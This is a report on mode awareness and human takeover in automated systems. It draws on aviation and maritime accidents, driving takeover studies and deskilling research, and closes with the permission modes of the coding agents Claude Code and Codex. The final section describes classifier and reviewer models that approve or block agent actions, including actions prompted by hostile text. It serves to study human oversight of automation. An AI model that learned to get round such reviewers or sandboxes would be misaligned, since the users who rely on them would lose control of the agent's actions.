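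The aborted take-off is a good test because the right action depends on the mode. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again if the pilot only pulls them back, but above that speed it leaves them where the pilot puts them. Of the four pilots who answered correctly, one didn't know the reason and was following what he took to be standard procedure.

The researchers also switched off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The related symbols disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, though they were looking straight at the display, so removing symbols is evidently a poor way to warn them.

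Several of these results measure what pilots said they would do, and they might do better with their hands on the levers. Two said they would hold the levers back "just in case", which might have worked. The researchers also chose rare situations, so the failure rates do not apply to ordinary flights. But pilots most need to understand the machine in rare situations, and routine flying gives them little reason to suspect that they don't understand it. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Asking operators whether they understand an assistant's modes is therefore a poor substitute for testing their understanding.

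### The Royal Majesty

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes an accident in which the crew did not notice a change of mode for a day and a half. The cruise ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995. Within an hour, the cable to its satellite antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from its last known position, its heading and its speed. Dead reckoning did not account for wind or current, but the autopilot kept steering by these estimates as though they were satellite positions.

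At about 22:25 the next evening, the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island with 1,509 people on board. It was about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The error had grown by only about half a mile an hour over some 34 hours, too slowly for anyone to notice from the ship's movement.

When the receiver lost the signal, it sounded an alarm for about a second. From then on it showed "DR", for dead reckoning, in small type beside a position that otherwise looked normal. To recognize the change, an officer who missed the alarm had to notice those letters and know what they meant.

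The checks that should have caught the error were less independent than they seemed. Officers regularly plotted the ship's position on a chart, but they took it from the same receiver. The autopilot compared the receiver's position with its own estimate, and the two agreed because both now came from the ship's heading and speed. A separate radio navigation system on the bridge could have revealed the error, but the officers treated it as a backup in case the satellite receiver failed, and they did not know it had failed. When a different buoy appeared on the radar roughly where they expected one, they mistook it for the expected buoy.

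The mode error came first and led the officers to misunderstand the situation. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise line, begins its statement of probable cause with the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system and the company's failure to prepare them properly for it. The criticism is fair, but better training would not have changed the two small letters. The autopilot needed to receive the quality of each position along with the position, and to raise an alarm that continued until somebody acknowledged it.

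### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 struck the seawall in front of the runway at San Francisco. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) reconstructs how the crew came to believe that the automatic throttle was looking after their speed:

1. The aircraft was too high on its approach. To descend faster, the pilot flying chose a mode that takes the aircraft to a preselected altitude.
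2. That altitude was 3,000 feet, set in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was already below it and began to climb.
3. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the automatic throttle into a mode labelled HOLD, in which it does not control speed.
4. He lowered the nose to get back to the right path. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed HOLD.
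5. The aircraft passed through the right path at about 500 feet, descending at 1,200 feet per minute with the engines still at idle.
6. The pilot monitoring called out "speed" at 90 feet and 110 knots, well below the planned 137 knots, and added power too late.

Three people died, and 99% of those on board survived.

The crew came close to restoring automatic speed control. The flight director is a display that guides the pilot's steering, and each pilot has a switch for it. According to the NTSB, the automatic throttle would have resumed controlling speed if both switches had been off at the same time while the autopilot was off. The crew turned off each switch, but never had both off at once. Pilots had an informal practice of turning the switches off and on again during circling approaches, in which an aircraft lines up with one runway and then manoeuvres to land on another. They did not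 do this on visual approaches like this one, and Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention it.

The mode display showed the word HOLD, which may suggest to someone who doesn't know the mode that the throttle is holding the speed. The airspeed indicator showed the speed falling, and reading it required no knowledge of modes. The NTSB's probable cause therefore includes inadequate monitoring of airspeed and a late decision to abandon the landing, as well as the unintended loss of speed control. The NTSB also lists the complexity of the automatic systems, and Boeing's and Asiana's poor explanations of it, as contributing factors that made a mode error more likely.

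Asiana argued that the automatic throttle should have kept the aircraft at the proper speed even after the pilot put it into HOLD, according to GBH's *NTSB Too Much Technology Too Little Training Caused Asiana Crash* (2014). The airline had an interest in blaming the design, but its suggestion is good. If the throttle prevented dangerously low speeds in every mode, confusing the modes would do much less harm. Pilots would then have to learn when this protection could override them.

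In the accident, the crew relied on automatic throttle control that had stopped. During the aborted take-off in Sarter and Woods's experiment, most pilots made the opposite mistake by overlooking automatic throttle control that would counteract their actions.

### Testing the remedies

Sarter and Woods recommend having few modes, which gives operators less to learn. They also acknowledge the pressures to add modes, since different customers want different functions and each mode may save fuel in some circumstances. Operators can still confuse modes when there are few of them. The *Royal Majesty* accident involved only two receiver states, satellite and estimated, and the officers mistook one for the other.

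Announcing every mode change would have helped on Asiana 214 if the announcements had been hard to miss. Sarter and Woods suggest using sound or touch, because pilots' eyes are already busy. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) recommends making each important signal distinct from all the others, so that one doesn't mask another. But people soon learn to ignore alerts if every change triggers one. It would be better to quietly confirm changes the operator has just commanded and to use a distinctive sound for changes nobody asked for. Under that rule, the system would still have confirmed the change to HOLD quietly if the software had counted the pilot's movement of the levers as a command. The distinctive sound is therefore also needed when a change results from something the operator did for another purpose.

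A person can miss an announcement, and a constant display of who owns each task, such as CODA's two columns, deals with that weakness. On the 777, such a display might have read "Speed: pilot", which is harder to misread than HOLD. It has to show "nobody" when nobody owns a task, since the pilots in the experiment were slow to notice missing symbols. It must also show what the machine is doing. A panel that showed only "Steering: autopilot" would have been correct but useless on the *Royal Majesty*, because the autopilot was steering to the planned route according to its position data.

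Advance notice works for changes that the machine can foresee, such as levelling off at a chosen altitude, but it couldn't have warned of the loose antenna cable. Sarter and Woods propose displays that trace past and expected behaviour, though they point out that expected behaviour depends on events that haven't happened yet. The machine could also show what a control will do before the operator uses it. At Bangalore, a message that choosing a lower altitude would now idle the engines might have stopped the pilot in time.

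Explanations given on request are useful to an operator who is surprised and wants to know why. The officers on the ship and the pilots of the 777 would not have asked for one, because they did not suspect that anything had changed. An explanation can correct a misunderstanding of how a mode works, but something else has to show the operator that the mode is on.

### Checking the machine against the operator's idea of it

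Designers can look for likely mode errors before anyone uses a system. In formal checking, they list the machine's states and the events that move it between them. They do the same for the simpler version an operator is likely to have in mind, then start both versions in the same mode and apply the same events to each. If the two end up in different modes, the designers have found a possible mode error.

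Suppose an assistant with the three usual modes follows these rules:

1. While its sensor works, an "up" button and a "down" button move it one mode at a time between monitoring, advisory and automatic.
2. If the sensor fails in automatic mode, the assistant falls back to advisory. In the other modes, a failure changes nothing.
3. When the sensor recovers, the assistant returns to the mode it was in before the failure.

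The operator knows the first two rules but believes that the assistant never raises its own mode. One sequence of events goes like this:

| Event | Actual mode | Mode the operator expects |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Advisory | Advisory |
| Operator presses "up" | Automatic | Automatic |
| Sensor fails | Advisory | Advisory |
| Sensor recovers | Automatic | Advisory |
| Operator presses "down" | Advisory | Monitoring |

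The danger begins when the sensor recovers, because the assistant then acts by itself while the operator still thinks that nothing will happen without approval. If the operator presses "up" at that point instead of "down", the assistant stays in automatic mode, which is now the mode the operator expects. The operator is right about the mode again but has learned nothing about the mistake.

A computer tries every event from every combination of actual and expected mode that it reaches, keeping track of whether the sensor is working, until it finds nothing new. Here it stops after nine combinations. In three of them, the actual and expected modes differ.

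The check also shows why the mistake is easy to make. During a sensor failure, the display shows the same "advisory" label whether the assistant will stay in advisory mode or return to automatic when the sensor recovers. A designer could add "automatic resumes when sensor recovers" to the label. A simpler fix is to have the assistant stay in advisory mode until someone presses "up", as the operator already expects. This removes all three mismatches without giving the operator another rule to learn.

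A paper co-written by Mumaw, a human-factors researcher, considers how this approach might have helped with the Boeing 737 MAX. It argues that formally modelling different perspectives during design can reveal gaps and conflicts between them. Pilots whose manual did not mention the MCAS software had no state for it in their mental model of the aircraft. Even a crude comparison would have exposed that gap if somebody had modelled what the pilots knew rather than what the engineers knew.

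The main difficulty is finding out what operators believe, since only the machine's rules are in its software. Sarter and Woods found that pilots of the same aircraft believed different things, so a designer may need to check several versions of operators' beliefs, including those of a novice who knows only the routine procedures. The check also doesn't show whether a person would notice the mismatch. An operator who looks at the label after the sensor recovers will see "automatic" and correct the mistake, but a busy operator may not look.

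### When explanation becomes another task

On 4 November 2010, an engine on Qantas flight 32 blew apart soon after take-off from Singapore, and the debris damaged many of the aircraft's systems. In *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017) describe how the crew spent much of the next 90 minutes or more working through alerts. The display often showed instructions to repeat actions they had already taken, while a fuel leak put the aircraft further out of balance. The crew made progress only when they stopped following these instructions and worked out which systems still functioned, and they landed safely.

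Mosier and colleagues compare this with an American Airlines flight from St. Louis in 2007. A light came on because a valve was stuck open, but the pilots weren't sure what it meant. When the engine caught fire moments later, the first officer seemed surprised, because he hadn't known that the valve could cause a fire. Unlike the Qantas crew, who had far too many messages, this crew could have used one more sentence explaining the light.

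Whether an explanation is worth showing depends on how often it saves more time than it takes to read. Suppose it takes 4 seconds to read and saves 30 seconds of investigation, but only after one mode change in ten. Showing it every time takes 4 seconds per change and saves an average of 3, so the operator loses time. If operators open it only when they need it, reading takes an average of 0.4 seconds per change and still saves 3. This assumes that operators know when they need it, so the system should automatically show that the mode has changed, even if it doesn't show why.

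Designers have proposed varying the amount of explanation. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend numbers and icons for simple, predictable situations, and always-visible graphs for complex and uncertain ones. Practitioners used this advice to evaluate real designs and helped revise it. This is evidence that designers can apply the advice, but not that it helps operators do better. The maritime *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, which covers 100 studies, proposes a display that estimates the operator's state and adjusts what it explains and when, to avoid overload.

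These proposals can conflict, because operators are often overloaded in complex situations. Presenting information so that people can understand it at a glance would satisfy both. For example, a line on a ship's existing chart showing the estimated position drifting away from an independent one is easier to understand than a paragraph about satellite signals. It also avoids adding another panel to read, which the US Army researchers blamed, on doubtful evidence, for extra workload with transparent displays.

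An adaptive display also depends on the same uncertain estimates of mental state as CODA. If it hides an explanation because the operator seems busy, the operator may assume there is nothing to explain. Such a display has modes of its own, which the operator must also track.

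## Taking control back

Operators who know which mode is on may still have to take a task back at short notice, because the assistant has failed, reached one of its limits or begun to do something harmful. A takeover is a handover in which the operator assumes a task the assistant was doing. It starts before the operator touches any control and continues for some time afterwards:

| Step | What the operator has to do | Illustrative time |
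|---|---|---|
| Notice | Realise that the assistant is no longer coping | 5 seconds |
| Understand | Work out what is happening and what the assistant was doing about it | 30 seconds |
| Decide | Choose an action | 10 seconds |
| Act | Carry it out | 5 seconds |
| Stabilise | Keep correcting until the situation is safe | 20 seconds |

The times are for an imaginary air traffic controller who takes back two aircraft on converging paths. They add up to 70 seconds. A takeover succeeds only if

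available time > notice + understand + decide + act + stabilise

where the available time runs from the moment the assistant stops coping, whether or not an alarm sounds, to the moment when harm occurs. If the aircraft will come too close in 60 seconds, this controller is ten seconds short, even though the button for reclaiming a flight works instantly. A perfect alarm would save at most the five seconds of noticing. A display that halved the time needed to understand the conflict would save 15, which is enough.

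An operator can therefore have the right to override an assistant but be unable to do so in time. The pilots at Bangalore had full authority over their engines but discovered the problem too late to correct it. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had about 34 hours to act but did not notice their problem in that time. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* cites Madeleine Clare Elish's term for operators who take the blame in such cases, the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

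### When the assistant fails

The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty people have in resuming a task from automation. Endsley, a human-factors researcher, distinguishes between detecting a failure and understanding the state of the system. An alarm helps mainly with detection.

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reasons from rules, and then made the system fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on their level of control while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from actively working on the problem to passively receiving answers. If so, better displays would solve only part of the problem, because people can look at the right information without doing anything with it.

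Later experiments gave mixed results. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe the pattern they expected, in which more automation helps while it works but hurts more when it fails, as a taller tree falls harder. Onnasch and colleagues had tested this in 2014 by pooling 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. An assistant had a higher degree of automation if it took on later stages of the work, such as choosing an action, or did more within a stage.

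They ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1. A positive correlation means the outcome rose with the degree of automation.

| Outcome | Experiments with data | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people resumed the task | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
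| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures show how consistently an outcome changed, not by how much. Onnasch and colleagues also counted two conditions as tied when the difference was not statistically significant, so a real effect in a small experiment could count as a tie. The participants were students in all but four of the experiments.

The pattern was sharper in six experiments that compared an assistant that only gathered and analysed information with one that also selected an action. The correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The two assistants differ in roughly the same way as monitoring and advisory modes, so operators may start to lose their ability to take over long before the assistant can act by itself. However, only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 correlation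 has very little support. Onnasch and colleagues found no degree of automation that brought benefits without any risk. They recommend that operators keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a difficult takeover would have serious consequences.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same pattern among licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews used a computerised procedure system with different levels of automation. With more automation, they performed no worse after failures, and their measured situation awareness rose.

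Wickens and colleagues replied that the failed part was a valve in the plant, while the procedure system kept working. They also objected that the awareness test measured whether crews knew which readings mattered, not what the readings were. They added that eight crews in each order of conditions might be too few to reveal an effect. The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

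The objection about the valve is convincing. A crew whose assistant still works has nothing to take over from it, so the experiment didn't test taking over. Its finding that automation need not weaken people's response to a fault in the plant is still useful. Wickens and colleagues concede in turn that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, and they regard the question as open. A designer can settle the question for one system by making the assistant fail without warning in a simulator while its future users are at the controls.

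### How long drivers take

Cars have produced by far the most data on takeover times. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average times from 129 studies, almost all of them in driving simulators. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles.

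Much of that range comes from differences in the experimental tasks. Drivers who had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds, while drivers who saw a 60-second countdown took nearly 20 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found shorter times when the situation was urgent, when the request came by sound or vibration, and when drivers had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. Times were longer when drivers were holding a phone or doing a visual task, and age had no consistent effect.

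Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds in experiments that allowed three seconds, and 3.04 seconds in experiments that allowed seven. So a published takeover time partly reflects the deadline the researchers chose.

A later meta-analysis of 51 studies, Sekadakis and Yannis's *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, also links longer allowances to slower takeovers, but puts the effect at only 1.8% for each extra second. It links urgent requests to takeover times 37% longer, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found that urgency shortened them. It also links heavier traffic to faster takeovers, but in an earlier experiment by Körber and colleagues, summarised by Liang and colleagues, young drivers with no other task slowed from 2.58 seconds in light traffic to 3.52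 in heavy traffic. The studies may have defined urgency differently or failed to separate the effect of traffic from that of other road features. Until researchers resolve these contradictions, a designer should not calculate a deadline by adding up published percentages.

A fast takeover isn't necessarily a good one. Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and swerving, more wandering within the lane and moderately more crashes. Researchers usually measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input, often defined as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake by more than 10%, so the measurement doesn't include stabilising the car.

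The average is also the wrong figure for setting a deadline, because a few drivers take much longer than the rest. Suppose the times follow a lognormal distribution, as response times often do, with an average of 3.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.2, close to what Körber and colleagues measured in heavy traffic. A deadline of 3.5 seconds would then be too short for 43% of drivers. A deadline of 7 seconds would be too short for about one in 80, and a deadline of 9.3 seconds for one in a thousand.

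Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long the driver will need to take back control in the current situation, then add a buffer. They think a longer buffer improves outcomes up to a point, after which outcomes worsen because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. This relationship is qualitative, so nobody can yet use it to calculate the best buffer. The prediction would also have to be good for the slowest drivers, for whom there is the least data.

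In a Volvo test-track experiment that The Straits Times mentions, almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. An average takeover time includes only people who took over, so it can look excellent even when nearly a third of drivers crash. The percentage alone doesn't show why they didn't respond. Drivers who were looking elsewhere needed an alarm, but those who saw the object and expected the car to brake misunderstood what the car would do. An experiment should report how many people did not respond and where they were looking, alongside the average takeover time for those who did respond.

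### Why these times don't fit slower work

An air traffic controller should not be given seven seconds to take back control just because drivers manage with seven. A driver who looks up usually sees the hazard through the windscreen, but a controller has to rebuild a picture of many aircraft, including where each is going and what its pilot has already been told, and much of that is not visible at a glance.

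Drivers can also act before they understand the situation. Braking is often a reasonable first response, and it gives them more time. A controller has no equivalent that suits every conflict, since an instruction that separates two aircraft may send one of them towards a third. The controller must also give the instruction by radio, and then the pilot must reply and the aircraft must turn.

In *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg point out that people taking over need to understand both the situation and how the automation had been handling it. This can take longer than doing the work without automation from the start. For example, if the assistant has just slowed one aircraft to make room for another, a controller who speeds it up again may create a conflict.

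Slower work can give people more time to respond. A shore-based supervisor may have ten minutes before a ship reaches a narrow channel, and a doctor may have an hour to reconsider a treatment. But slow systems may fail without any request to take over, and the operator may be in another room or busy with another ship. Driving experiments usually begin with a clear signal to someone in the driver's seat. The factors they study, particularly the effect of a distracting task, are worth testing in other kinds of work, but each kind needs its own measurements of all five steps.

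### Losing the skill as well as the picture

An operator can also fail because their manual skill has faded. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* counts lost awareness and lost manual skill as separate parts of the out-of-the-loop problem. The two can look the same to an observer but need different remedies. A controller who has not followed the traffic for ten minutes needs a good briefing, but one who has not separated aircraft unaided for a year may understand the traffic fully and still choose a poor solution.

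*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland as they looked for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The centres had introduced an AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

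The drop of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients and is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the study was observational and did not randomly assign patients to aided or unaided examinations, so the unaided patients in the second period may have had fewer growths to find. The centres had also become much busier, with 1,382 aided and unaided examinations in the second period, and critics suggested that tired or hurried doctors might explain the drop.

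The aided examinations make the result harder to interpret. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is higher than the unaided rate in the same period but lower than the rate before the AI was introduced. Either the doctors lost more skill than the AI made up for, or the patients or working conditions had changed. Showing the same recorded examinations to doctors before and after a period of AI use would rule out a difference in patients. A comparison group that never used the AI would help to rule out a change in working conditions.

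The study gives good reason to measure unaided performance after introducing an assistant, but it does not yet prove that the assistant caused the decline. Other designs may have the opposite effect. People who made their own choice before the Cognitive Shadow commented stayed more accurate after the researchers removed it, whereas the chess players who were given a move played worse on the following moves. If this difference also occurs outside the laboratory, having operators decide first may protect their skill as well as their judgement.

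### Practice without the assistant

Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally to keep their skills, as The Straits Times notes. Hand-flying a planned approach is good practice for the last two steps of a takeover. It does less for noticing and understanding, because a pilot who has chosen to fly by hand is already paying attention and knows who is in control. Operators also need drills that begin with an unexpected failure during automatic operation. None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis gave participants advance training in automation failures, so performance may fall less among people who have practised than it did in those experiments.

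Practising without the AI on real work can cause harm. Suppose an AI raises the share of patients in whom a doctor finds a growth from 25% to 30%, and a clinic does one examination in ten without it. Among 1,000 patients, the clinic would then miss growths in about five people whom the AI would have helped. Practising on recorded examinations avoids that harm but doesn't give doctors practice in handling the instrument. A clinic could use recordings often and reserve unaided examinations for cases where a second doctor checks the result.

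Another remedy is to return a task to the operator briefly, as in the 1996 engine-monitoring experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy. Participants worked through three 30-minute sessions, and in the middle of the second, the system gave some of them the engine task for ten minutes. These participants detected faults better afterwards, once the engine task was automatic again. Detection improved whether the system returned the task to everyone in a group on schedule or only to those who had been monitoring badly.

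This is fairly direct evidence that returning control temporarily helps people notice failures. It is weaker evidence that this helps them decide what to do next, and it doesn't show whether the benefit lasts for months. Ten minutes in each of 220 shifts would add up to about 37 hours of practice a year, which might preserve some skill, but that would need a separate test. Each return is also a handover that could cause confusion, so it is best done in a quiet period. The army experiment on voluntary handovers gives some reason to let alert operators choose the moment.

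### Stepping down through advisory mode

An assistant that reaches a limit can fall back from automatic to advisory mode and keep recommending actions, instead of handing back the whole task at once. In the example of the converging aircraft, a recommendation such as "turn the northern aircraft left" might cut the time the controller needs to understand the situation and decide from 40 seconds to 20, which would leave ten seconds to spare.

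*A Computerized Operator Support System Prototype* (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2015) describes a prototype built to help operators in nuclear control rooms. It combines alarms, computerised procedures, a diagram of the pipes and a module that recommends actions, and it leaves the operator in charge. In the demonstrations, coolant leaks from the reactor's primary circuit outside the containment building, and the crew must shut the reactor down unless they deal with the leak very quickly. The researchers had yet to fully test whether the prototype improves operators' performance.

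Switching from automatic to advisory mode makes sense only if the assistant can still give sound advice after losing the ability to act. A grid assistant that has lost its connection to the circuit breakers can still do so, but one that has lost half its sensors may give confident, wrong advice when the operator has least time to check it. In that case, it should stop making recommendations, fall back to monitoring mode, and mark the readings that may be unreliable.

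The case for stepping down gradually rests mostly on reasoning, because the experiments on the degree of automation did not compare gradual reductions with sudden ones. They compared settings that stayed the same until something failed. Stepping down gradually also adds a mode change during an emergency, which creates another chance of mode error. The assistant would have to announce the change by saying how the work will be affected, for example "I will not turn these aircraft unless you approve it".

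### A workspace for the edge of the assistant's authority

Nylin and colleagues propose the Autonomy Degradation Workspace, a design meant to avoid sudden takeovers altogether. In their imagined future control centre, the automation resolves conflicts between aircraft while the controller sets goals and makes longer-term plans. When a decision is beyond the automation's authority, it consults the controller about that decision only and continues with the rest of the work.

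In their example, two aircraft at the same altitude will pass less than five nautical miles apart, the minimum allowed. The most efficient solution is to turn one of them right, but this would take it 1.7 miles closer to the neighbouring sector than the rules permit. The automation cannot ask the neighbouring controller for an exception. It can also turn the aircraft left, which is legal but longer. The process has four steps:

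1. The automation identifies a decision that it cannot make alone.
2. It works out whether to consult the controller, when, and in what form.
3. The controller reads the question and answers it, after calling the neighbouring sector if necessary.
4. The automation carries out the right turn if the answer is yes and the left turn if it is no.

The wording of the automation's question greatly affects how much the controller must work out before answering. "Should I turn this aircraft left or right?" would require the controller to study the traffic and compare what each turn involved. Nylin and colleagues would instead have the automation propose flying 1.7 miles closer to the sector border than allowed, report that it has found no conflicting traffic there, and ask whether this is acceptable. The controller can answer that without reconstructing the whole conflict.

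When the automation can ask the controller a question depends on the latest moment for an answer, a fixed minimum time that the controller must have to respond, and an earliest moment for asking, which the controller can adjust. Suppose the aircraft must turn at 10:10, the controller needs at least one minute, and the earliest moment is five minutes before the turn. The automation may then ask at any time from 10:05 to 10:09, and it uses signs such as eye movements and activity on the controls to choose a quiet moment. If it finds none, it turns the aircraft left without asking.

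It also turns left if the controller does not answer. By the silence test, the automation is in automatic mode for resolving the conflict and in advisory mode for breaking the rule about the border. This arrangement is elegant because a controller's silence may add some miles to the flight but never makes it less safe. Nylin and colleagues limit the design to such non-critical cases and leave emergencies to alarms and backup systems.

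That limit excludes the hardest takeovers. If the automation has no acceptable second choice, or hasn't detected that its data are wrong, it can't prepare a question several minutes ahead for the controller to answer calmly. Nylin and colleagues developed the concept using one scripted scenario in a traffic simulator, and report no test with controllers. They conclude that controllers would not need to monitor the automation because their model of the work includes no such monitoring. But they drew the model themselves, so the absence of monitoring is an assumption about controllers, not a finding.

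The design could also worsen the loss of skill. A controller who spends years approving exceptions and setting goals gets little practice at separating aircraft, the skill an emergency would require. A control centre that adopted the workspace would need to give controllers regular unaided practice, or have emergency plans that do not depend on this skill.

### If nobody responds

A takeover request needs a default response for when no one answers. If the assistant can't safely continue, the best default is often a holding state, in which the system can remain for a while without help. A car may stop at the side of the road, while an aircraft in flight may circle because it can't stop.

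Nuclear plants have long relied on such states. Ulrich and colleagues explain that automatic protection systems put the plant in a safe and known condition, for example by shutting down the reactor. Their thresholds have to be conservative, so the plant sometimes shuts down when a well-informed crew could have kept it running. The industry has accepted the lost production because a late or mistaken response could be worse. A holding state is easier to trust than a takeover partly because engineers can test it thoroughly in advance, without having to guess how alert an operator will be.

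The system needs time to reach the holding state, which leaves the operator less time to take over. If the ship is ten minutes from the channel and needs four minutes to stop, the supervisor on shore has only six minutes to take over. If all five steps together take seven minutes, the ship must raise the alarm at least a minute earlier or begin to stop without waiting for an answer.

The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* finds that unsafe actions by ships' remote operators are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. A supervisor who wakes to an alarm and takes control halfway through the stopping manoeuvre might well make matters worse. The ship should therefore finish stopping unless the supervisor deliberately cancels the manoeuvre, and merely touching the controls should not cancel it.

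What counts as safe also depends on location. A ship that stops in open water may be fine for hours, but one that stops in a busy shipping lane obstructs other vessels, and one without an anchor down will drift. Designers need to specify where the system may hold, for how long, and whom it calls next. A drug pump can hold its last rate only until the syringe is empty, so its alarm has to reach a second nurse well before then.

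## The three modes in language-model agents

A language model by itself only produces text. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) calls it an agent once it has tools that let it act, such as by running code or messaging other agents. People use two such agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, mainly to write software. Nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its public programming interface were for software engineering. Customer service, sales and finance each made up a few per cent at most.

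The operator of a language-model agent is the user who gives it a task. Both products let the user choose how much the agent may do without asking. Neither maker uses the words monitoring, advisory and automatic as this report does, but most of the settings can be sorted into these modes by what happens when the user does nothing.

### What the settings allow

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six permission modes for Claude Code, which differ in what the agent may do without asking. In plan mode, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan, but does not edit the source code until the user approves. In manual mode, it asks before most edits, commands and network connections. In accept-edits mode, it may change files in the working folder without asking. In don't-ask mode, it may do only what the user has approved beforehand. In bypass mode,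 it may do nearly everything, and Anthropic recommends this mode only inside an isolated container or virtual machine. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in the user's place.

Codex splits the choice of mode between a sandbox and an approval policy. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the computer's operating system enforces the sandbox, which limits which files the agent can change and whether it can reach the network. The approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask before going beyond those limits.

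| Setting | What runs without asking | If the user does nothing | Nearest mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, plan | Reading and exploring | No edits | Advisory |
| Claude Code, Manual | Reading | Edits and most commands wait | Advisory |
| Claude Code, accept edits | Reading, and file changes in the working folder | Edits go ahead, most other commands wait | Automatic for edits, advisory for the rest |
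| Claude Code, auto | Whatever the classifier lets through | The work goes ahead | Automatic |
| Claude Code, don't ask | Pre-approved tools | Listed actions go ahead, the rest never happen | Automatic |
| Claude Code, bypass | Nearly everything | The work goes ahead | Automatic |
| Codex, read-only with approval | Reading and answering | No changes | Advisory |
| Codex, workspace with approval | Reading, edits and commands in the workspace | Work inside goes ahead, the rest waits | Automatic inside, advisory at the edge |
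| Codex, Auto-review | The same, plus whatever a reviewer agent approves | The work goes ahead | Automatic |
| Codex, full access | Everything | The work goes ahead | Automatic |

No row in the table describes a monitoring mode, in which the agent would watch the user work and point out mistakes. An agent in plan mode or a read-only sandbox makes no changes, but it doesn't monitor the user either. A user can ask the agent to review their own code, but that is a task, not a permission setting.

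Automatic mode in these agents also lacks a veto window. CODA announces that it will take a task and counts down, whereas a coding agent usually runs the command without waiting. The user can interrupt, but a command that deletes a file may finish before anyone has read it. The user's main protection is being able to undo the change afterwards. OpenAI builds this into its defaults. Codex recommends the workspace setting for folders under version control, which keeps earlier copies of every file, and the read-only setting for other folders. This rule is sensible for files, but version control can't undo actions such as sending an email.

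Don't-ask mode fits the definitions least well. For actions on the list, it is automatic mode with tight limits. For all others, it is closer to a ban than to advisory mode, because the software refuses them immediately, without giving anyone a chance to approve, and the agent carries on without them.

### Reading the label

Claude Code shows its current mode as a line of text in the terminal's status bar, such as "manual mode on". The user changes mode by pressing Shift+Tab. According to Anthropic, pressing the same keys exits plan mode when no question is open, but approves the plan when the approval question is on the screen. A user who means to back out of planning could therefore start the editing by mistake. This is the same kind of trap as the altitude control at Bangalore, though with much less at stake.

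Mode names can also be misleading. The configuration value for Manual mode is `default`, but most sessions no longer start in that mode. Anthropic made auto mode the starting mode for individual and team subscriptions in August 2026, and later versions extended this to terminal sessions on every plan. OpenAI's security page calls the combination of a workspace sandbox and user approval "Auto", so a person who moved from Codex to Claude Code might expect "auto" to stop and ask at the sandbox boundary. The menu in OpenAI's Chinese-language permissions page, *权限*, labels the same combination "Ask for approval", which is much better because it describes what the user will have to do.

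Some answers to approval prompts also change the mode. In Manual mode, the prompt to approve a command may offer "Yes, and switch to auto mode", and the first option for approving a plan is usually to start work in auto mode. The user formally makes the switch, so this is adaptable automation. But a user concentrating on whether one command is safe may give little thought to the commands that will follow in auto mode.

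### When another model gives the approval

Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer a reviewer that stands in for the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, reading and ordinary edits in the working folder need no review. Most other actions go to a classifier, which blocks those that go beyond the user's request, affect unrecognised systems, or seem to result from hostile text the agent has read. In Codex, the agent works inside its sandbox, and the reviewer checks only requests to leave it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says this changes the reviewer but not the sandbox.

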